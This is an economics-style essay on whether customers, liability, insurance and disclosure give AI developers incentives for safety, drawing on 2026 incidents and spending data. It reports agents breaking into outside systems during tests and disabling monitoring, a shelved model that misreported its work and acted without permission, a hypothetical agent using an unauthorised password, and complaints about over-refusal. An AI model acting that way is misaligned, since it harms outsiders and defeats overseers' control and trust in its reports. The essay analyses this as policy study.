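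Many companies cancel individual AI projects. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had dropped 46% of its proofs of concept, the small trials that come before full use. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles. Privacy and security concerns are worries about failure, but a company can have them without having had an incident.

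Failure is also hard to separate from lack of benefit. Suppose an AI assistant saves 10 minutes per task, but repairing a bad answer takes 40 minutes. If one answer in ten is bad, the company saves 6 minutes per task on average (10 − 0.1 × 40). If one in four is bad, it saves nothing. A manager who cancels at that point will probably report in a survey that the project had no return, even though errors were the reason.

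In an often-quoted forecast from June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner didn't say how many of the cancellations each cause would explain. A 40% cancellation rate wouldn't necessarily mean that companies were turning against agents, because they could start more projects than they ended.

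Later research by Gartner (2026) found that 43% of buying teams scale back their original AI plans when leadership is inconsistent and nobody manages conflict. These teams often bought in a hurry because a board or chief executive wanted them to. Buyers may also cut back without any incident because they doubt the return on AI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, notes that even OpenAI's own study of business use left the question of return open.

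Reliability still matters to buyers. In a survey of 820 people in the first half of 2026, cited in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a top challenge in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security. Many buyers evidently adopt AI despite these concerns.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

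In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. It judged that the models had acted recklessly (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

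These incidents are a useful test because they were visible and there was little doubt about whose models were responsible. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the Hugging Face break-in for several days. A customer could reasonably ask whether a company that had lost track of its own agents could control the ones it sold.

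The best public data on what customers did come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Its index tracks the share of its US business customers that pay each AI supplier. The figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* for June, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* for August, and from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, for October. The September figures follow from the changes Kharazian gives.

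| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 points |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 points |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | 4.0 points |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 3.1 points |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 points |

OpenAI gained only a few customers in July and August, but its growth was already slow before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew by 1.5 points in June, 0.9 in July and 0.2 in August, then shrank in September. If the incident had driven customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, the lead should have grown faster in August, the first full month after the news. By 24 August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) was already reporting a recovery for OpenAI.

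However, Anthropic is a poor comparison group because it disclosed the first of its own incidents on 30 July. Customers worried about both companies would have had to use another supplier. According to CNN and The Indian Express, models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests, so few large American suppliers were free of such incidents.

Smaller alternatives grew, but the growth doesn't appear to be a reaction to the break-ins. Among businesses that buy AI, the share using platforms that offer many models, including open-source and Chinese ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. It continued at about the same pace, reaching 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. The share of all businesses paying Elon Musk's AI company was about 4% in both July and September, then jumped to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes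 the jump to a coding product and a popular agent.

### Spending can fall without a cancellation

The Decoder points out that Ramp counts which companies pay a supplier, not how much they use or spend. This limitation is serious because many companies pay both leading suppliers. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares add up to 85.4%. So at least 28.6% of businesses (85.4 − 56.8) paid both, including at least 70% of OpenAI's customers. Such a company could move nearly all its work from one supplier to the other and still count as a customer of both.

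Ramp found that among the top 1% of businesses by AI spending, the median company spent $7,205 per employee in August, 9.7% less than in July. This group provides about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. Ramp attributes the drop to summer holidays, price cuts and a shift to cheaper models. The median had risen to $10,200 by October, which supports that explanation, since customers who had lost trust in July would be unlikely to spend so much more three months later. These estimates come from few companies, and Ramp revises them.

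Prices had been falling since well before the break-ins. The average price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September, so a customer would have had to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) already described resistance to AI costs in June. Some companies told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for their staff because these performed well enough.

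Engineering teams, the main users of coding agents, spent less in October than at their summer peak. Kharazian reports that their usage was still rising, so the lower spending doesn't seem to reflect a retreat from agents. Customer support and related teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks some of these teams may be deploying customer service chatbots, the kind of product that embarrassed Air Canada. If so, neither the earlier chatbot failures nor the break-ins kept other companies from buying them.

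The break-ins could have made companies more reluctant to let agents work unsupervised, without making them cancel anything. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that businesses' token use still follows the working week and falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people direct most of it. The share used at weekends isn't rising. Fear of agents acting on their own could be one reason, but so could the difficulty of finding work that an agent can do alone.

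Ramp's customers are more likely than other businesses to adopt technology early, so its data may not show a reaction among cautious banks or hospitals. Large companies may also have privately asked for new contract terms, such as limits on what an agent can access or a promise to report incidents quickly. No major customer seems to have said publicly that it left OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins, but few would have a reason to announce it.

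Securities filings may also show whether businesses are pulling back. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models could take harmful actions without human involvement. The company also warns that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection, but that warning is about its dispute with the Pentagon, not the break-ins.

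### Why the revenue figures don't settle it

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. The break-ins also became public in the third quarter, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the slowdown.

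Anthropic's growth rate fell mostly because its quarterly revenue was already larger. The growth rates and the first-half total imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic therefore added nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third. If it had added as much in the third quarter as in the second, its growth rate would still have dropped to about 59%.

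The remaining shortfall has several plausible causes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists customers' dislike of some recent Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, a strong competing model from OpenAI, and possibly the season. Fable 5 also cost about twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, and in its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Falling prices reduced revenue even from customers who had not cut their use. Anthropic's first disclosure came a third of the way through the quarter, so customers could have reacted to it only in the last two thirds.

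OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Journalists had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios later explained that this included partners' sales in full. The difference between the September and November figures therefore does not reflect a fall in revenue.

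OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown quickly in the same quarter as the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September, an average rate of $40 billion a year. If the rate was near $50 billion by the end of September, it must have risen during the quarter. The comparison is rough because companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways.

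The flat period from September to November is harder to interpret. It began two months after the break-in, which would be a slow reaction for customers who can leave at once. But OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, during the flat period. Businesses still increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens that month, but only by 2.1%, according to Kharazian's data. OpenAI also earns a lot from individual subscribers, who may have had different reasons to leave or stay. Total revenue combines both groups, and it doesn't show whether customers left or paid less for the same work.

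### The victims were not the customers

The break-ins mainly harmed companies that had not bought the agents. An insurer using OpenAI's models to summarise claims, for example, would have lost nothing. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the same models had also entered a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform.

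Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers and those that hurt outsiders therefore roughly fits the spending data. Customers may have been alarmed by the news, but they had little to gain by leaving a product that still worked for them. The distinction also implies that customers would react much more strongly if an agent broke into their own systems, or if lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI raised the seller's costs and therefore its prices.

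Customers complained instead about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, and in September Anthropic updated its models to address these concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. This does not necessarily make the models less safe, because more accurate safeguards can also interrupt less often. But customers notice a blocked request immediately, and most will never see the break-in that a safeguard prevented. In the same week, OpenAI warned that its new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, which risked frustrating some customers to prevent harm that would probably fall on others.

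Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also slowed its model development in August while it overhauled its research and training systems. The slowdown set OpenAI back in its race with Anthropic, and the company chose it even though it had not visibly lost business customers. Its reasons could have been fear of regulators, lawsuits or a worse accident, or its own standards.

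A future failure that hurts customers may take longer to reduce sellers' revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. By June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the following three months. As that amount grows, more customers will have to keep paying for a while even if they lose confidence in the product.

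## What do these buying patterns do to sellers' incentives for safety?

OpenAI did not visibly lose business customers after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and most sellers in the earlier cases also kept most of their buyers. Under the skimping condition, S > q × d × W, a seller gains from a shortcut if it saves more than the profit the seller can expect to lose when customers leave. The seller in the earlier example can save $10 million and has a customer base worth $500 million. This table uses invented values of d to show how three common problems can make a shortcut profitable for this seller.

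| Situation | q | d | Expected loss | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see the failure, suffer from it and can leave | 0.2 | 20% | $20 million | No |
| Only outsiders suffer | 0.2 | 2% | $2 million | Yes |
| Customers hear of about a third of failures | 0.085 | 20% | $8.5 million | Yes |
| Customers are locked in | 0.2 | 3% | $3 million | Yes |

When outsiders bear the harm, d is low because customers may know whose product failed but have little reason to leave. Lock-in also lowers d, but in that case customers want to leave and find it too hard to switch. Lock-in raises W as well, since captive customers stay longer, but this gives the seller no added incentive for safety if failures don't endanger that profit.

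Hidden failures lower q. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, OpenAI had disclosed at most about 34% of the incidents, the share used for the table's q of 0.085. Many of the incidents may have harmed nobody, so customers would not have reacted to all of them even if OpenAI had disclosed them all.

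The saving, S, can also be large. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models will use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running such models could save about $200 million by not monitoring them. With a q of 0.04 and a customer base worth $50 billion, more than 10% of customers would have to leave before skipping the monitoring became unprofitable.

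### The case that markets are enough

Repeat business gives the largest AI companies a lot to lose. If W is $50 billion and q is 0.2, a failure that would drive away 1% of customers has an expected cost of $100 million, which would justify a lot of testing. But the savings from shortcuts also grow with the company, as the monitoring example shows, so a large W doesn't by itself show that a company has enough incentive to prevent failures.

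Expert buyers can also protect buyers who know less. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's second sepsis model silently before considering whether to use it, and the Navy tested drone vessels at sea before ordering 30 of them. If a seller gives every customer the same product, it has to satisfy the careful ones to keep their business, and the others benefit without testing anything. This protection is weaker when performance depends on the site. The original sepsis model did much better at some health systems than at others, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence that the model would work at another.

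Competitors have a reason to advertise reliability. In theory, this can force nearly all of them to publish their results. The safest company publishes first, buyers assume that the silent ones are worse, the next safest then publishes too, and so on down to the worst. Waymo publishes its crash record, but other robotaxi companies kept their driverless mileage private, and Cruise raised billions of dollars while doing so. This only works if buyers treat silence as bad news, and many apparently don't.

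The best argument for markets is that sellers may fix their products because they fear losing customers. In Klein and Leffler's model, this threat works so well that no seller cheats and no customer leaves, so markets can discipline sellers strongly even when few customers leave. Counting only cancellations would therefore miss some improvements. For example, Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, and Anduril repaired Ghost X after it crashed near soldiers.

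If fear of losing customers drives repairs, sellers should act fastest where customers can leave easily and suffer from the fault themselves. The cases fit this reasonably well. Replit's customers could leave at any time, and the company announced its fix almost at once. Epic's customers could not easily leave, and most of those using its sepsis model were still on the criticised version nearly four years after the Michigan study. The people whom Robodebt wrongly billed were not customers, and the scheme ran for about three years after the first press reports. So few cases can't prove the point, but they suggest that fear of losing customers drives repairs for some products but not others.

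### The case that they are not

Outsiders such as Hugging Face often bear the harm, and they have no purchases to withdraw. Customers do sometimes punish a company for things unrelated to its product, which is the best counterargument. The lost Tesla sales that Gillingham and colleagues attributed to Elon Musk's politics imply a very large d. But that case involved a famous man, a visible consumer product and years of publicity. A company that uses a model to sort invoices is much less likely to drop it because it harmed a stranger.

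Rare disasters are a harder problem because they give buyers little to learn from. Suppose a careless developer causes a disaster once in 10,000 customer-years and a careful one once in 100,000. With 1,000 customers, the careless developer has a 74% chance of avoiding a disaster for three years, and the careful one has a 97% chance. A buyer who starts out 80% sure that a developer is careful should be only 84% sure after three years without a disaster. A careful developer therefore gains almost no reputation from its care, and a careless one will probably look just as good until it causes a disaster.

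Small failures can give some warning of disasters. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, did limited damage and prompted OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. If disasters and minor incidents have the same causes, preventing minor incidents also helps prevent disasters. But that depends on developers looking for minor incidents and telling others about them, and a disaster with a new cause may happen without any minor incidents before it.

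Speed also wins contracts. The Navy's leaders praised Saronic for moving from prototype to production in under a year, although one of its boats had been in a collision. A seller that skips six months of testing saves the cost of the tests and may win an order that would have gone to a slower competitor, so S includes the profit on that order. One good reason to rush a cheap drone whose crew can see its failures is that use may be the quickest way to find faults. For example, Helsing's HF-1 did badly in Ukraine until soldiers complained and the company improved it. But that is a poor reason to rush software whose first serious failure could kill many people.

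### Reliability for customers, safety for others

Much of the disagreement comes from treating reliability and safety as the same quality. Suppose a company asks an agent to update a supplier list, and the agent finds a password it has no permission to use. Using the password would get the customer the finished list but intrude on someone else's account, while stopping to ask would make the customer wait. A seller competing for that customer has a reason to make its agent persistent, and no commercial reason to protect the account's owner unless the customer might get into trouble too.

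Many faults hurt both buyers and outsiders. An agent that lies about what it has done harms its user and anyone who relies on the user's work, so sellers will probably put real effort into making agents more honest. Outsiders benefit without paying for it. But buyers can object to safety measures that protect other people, as Anthropic's customers did when they complained about refusals of legitimate requests. Market pressure can therefore make a product safer in one way and less safe in another.

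### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that customers were expecting and that it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done, and more willing to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

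*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wants its models to be safe both internally and when it ships them to users. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving the model therefore delayed the release by perhaps a month or two and cost OpenAI whatever it had spent on the shelved version.

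OpenAI may have refused to ship the product for the ordinary commercial reason that it was defective. Both faults would have harmed paying customers, since a business can't safely delegate work to an agent that misreports its actions or exceeds its instructions. But there is no evidence that OpenAI expected to lose sales. Its share of business customers on Ramp had not fallen after the July break-in, and it has published no estimate of how the release would have affected revenue.

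Political pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the company that month. According to TechSpot, an earlier slowdown, in August, came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

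The August slowdown is harder to explain as an effort to please customers. Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued while OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on hold for longer. Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, though it might eventually delay better models.

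OpenAI's later statements suggest that it doesn't expect the market to reward such restraint. On 30 November it proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, reports that the company said its pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has also asked for "government interventions that shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It has an interest in making its sacrifice look large, and shared rules would slow its competitors as well. Still, a company that expected to gain customers through caution would have less need to ask governments to change the incentives.

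Competitors' choices can also undo a developer's restraint. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) describes how Meta pressed ahead in August while OpenAI slowed down. In April 2025, OpenAI had added to its safety framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can accept a short delay despite such pressure, but not how long a delay it would accept.

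### Liability

Courts can make a seller pay for harm even if every customer stays. In the earlier example, skimping on safety added a 50% chance of a serious failure. If victims won $200 million after one in five such failures, skimping would cost the seller an expected $20 million in damages (0.5 × 0.2 × $200 million), so a shortcut that saved $10 million would no longer be profitable. Making buyers pay damages can help too. In the updating example, the buyer who read the audit would keep the system only if other people bore half of each loss. If courts made that buyer pay for the other half as well, it would drop the system.

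California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means endangering or interfering with a whole community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled yet.

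The penalty OpenAI could face depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. If a court instead counted each Californian OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under California's consumer laws, after counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

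Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. A court order to change its practices would work like regulation, since it would require specific precautions instead of letting the company weigh their cost against the expected damages.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over a wider set of alleged harms, including a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. Under strict liability, a seller can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, according to the complaint filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office. Personal liability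 matters because executives can profit from fast growth and leave before the company pays for the consequences.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examines a 1994 US law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they reached a certain age. When liability expired, the probability of an accident fell by about 14%, apparently because owners and pilots became more careful. The manufacturers had already built those planes, so the study can't show how liability affects design. But it suggests that moving losses to the seller can make buyers less careful, which would matter for hospitals or armies that are supposed to check their software's output.

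Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A startup with $50 million that could cause $2 billion of harm has only $50 million at stake. Lawsuits can also discourage openness. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it's legally safer not to investigate, or at least not to publish.

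### Insurance

Insurance could turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. Suppose a developer has a 2% annual chance of causing $1 billion of insured harm. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $20 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save $10 million a year, so the developer would have a reason to adopt it before any accident. If the insurer couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones and charged them all the same, that reason would disappear.

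According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Moral hazard arises because an insured company bears less of any loss, so it has less reason to be careful. Insurers can counteract this by setting each company's price individually, leaving it with part of the loss, monitoring its behaviour and refusing to cover unsafe practices. They can also pay for safety research. Trout thinks insurance is most likely to reduce catastrophic harm to outsiders, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

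Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win market share, and encouraging customers to comply only superficially or hide information. Catastrophes are also hard to price because claims would be rare. Ten developers with a 1% annual risk each would together produce about one a decade. Trout therefore favours a narrow legal requirement for the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer would have no rival to undercut its prices, and it would keep the benefits of its own safety research. Trout doubts that such an insurer would be created without government action.

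The policies on sale so far mostly cover smaller losses. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy from the startup Armilla that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy could cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not one that had always been 85% accurate. Other insurers have moved to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion avoids moral hazard by leaving the whole loss with the company that caused it, but it also leaves insurers with no reason to inspect that company.

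Insurance for buyers may even weaken the pressure on sellers. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which 300 firms chose among four AI suppliers over 300 days. A small language model made the firms' decisions, and the firms' losses came from the errors of an AI agent doing office tasks such as clearing out files and drafting emails. With insurance, 84.38% of firms had adopted AI by the end and an average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt, compared with 74.97% and 4.33 without insurance.

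The simulation doesn't test whether suppliers become safer, because the researchers fixed each supplier's level of risk and held moral hazard constant. They also ran each version of the market only three times, so the bankruptcy figures come from 13 failed firms without insurance and 4 with it. Insured firms made longer commitments to their suppliers, and panic after failures spread less. That's good for adoption but worrying for anyone relying on market discipline. In a real market it would probably lower d, so an unsafe supplier would have less to fear from an accident.

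### Procurement terms

Buyers can demand better terms before they sign, when they have the most leverage. Testing a product on local data shows its failures to the people who decide whether to buy it, which raises q. Testing can change decisions: Baden-Württemberg and Amsterdam both rejected risk tools after their own trials. But it costs money, and the buyers who need it most are often least able to do it. Independent hospitals, for instance, test their predictive models much less than hospitals in larger systems do. Shared testing by groups of similar hospitals would be cheaper, though it wouldn't replace a final check at each site.

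Payment by performance gives sellers a stronger incentive for safety, because failures cost them money before any customer leaves. Suppose a seller charges $1 per use and agrees to refund $200 for every failure. If its product fails once in 1,000 uses, it refunds an average of 20 cents per use and keeps 80 cents. If the product fails once in 100 uses, it refunds an average of $2 per use and loses $1. A seller who knows its product is unreliable will refuse such a contract, so a buyer can treat a seller's willingness to offer one as some evidence of reliability.

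Tying sellers' pay to performance has worked for aircraft engines. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared airlines that paid for repairs as they arose with airlines that paid according to how much their engines flew. After adjusting for which customers chose which contract, it estimated that engines were 25% to 40% more reliable when payment depended on flying. Germany's drone contracts apply the same idea more crudely, withholding most of the money until a drone qualifies.

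Engine stoppages are much easier to count than sepsis cases that an alert system missed. For a credence good, the buyer and seller may never agree on how many failures occurred, and the seller will improve whatever the contract measures. Ukraine's points scheme awards points for hits on the enemy and deducts none for harm to civilians. A fraud tool whose supplier earned a share of recovered debts would be worse still, because each unchallenged false accusation would earn the supplier money.

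Exit rights raise d by making it easier to leave. They include short contract terms, the right to cancel for poor performance, and a promise from the seller to hand over data in a form that competitors can use. Buyers have to pay for this flexibility. Anthropic, for example, offers lower prices to businesses that give it up, and a finance department will see the discount every month, while the right to leave may never be useful. Exit rights are also worth little without a good alternative. The Pentagon could order Claude out of its systems within six months partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

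These terms will protect outsiders only if buyers care what happens to them. Public agencies have more reason to care than businesses do, because many of the people their systems harm can vote or sue. For example, a city could require a facial recognition supplier to pay part of the settlement after a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit.

### Incident disclosure

As the updating example showed, buyers can learn much more from counts of both failures and uses than from news that a product has failed somewhere. Regulators could require sellers to report both counts, or large buyers could make reporting them a condition of renewing a contract.

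The incidents in California's lawsuit show why a count alone is not enough. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 8,000 test runs, a rate of 1%, but much less so in 8 million. OpenAI may also have found more incidents than its competitors because it looked harder. A developer with weak monitoring could report three incidents and seem safer than one with good monitoring that reports 80. Useful disclosure would therefore have to include how the developer searched, what share of runs it monitored and what it counted as an incident, and someone independent would have to check this information.

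Even good disclosure may not change behaviour. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the data, attributed the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the earlier figures, and found no clear benefit from the grades. Conditions for disclosure were unusually favourable there, because diners can walk to another restaurant and would themselves suffer from a bad one.

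AI buyers who are locked in, or whose systems mainly harm other people, have less reason than diners to act on a bad grade. In those cases, failure rates may be more useful to others. An insurer could use them to set premiums, a court could use them to judge whether a developer should have foreseen an accident, and a purchasing office could write them into a contract. Developers who expect these uses will be tempted to report as little as possible, so a reporting rule would probably need larger penalties for concealing incidents than for the incidents themselves.
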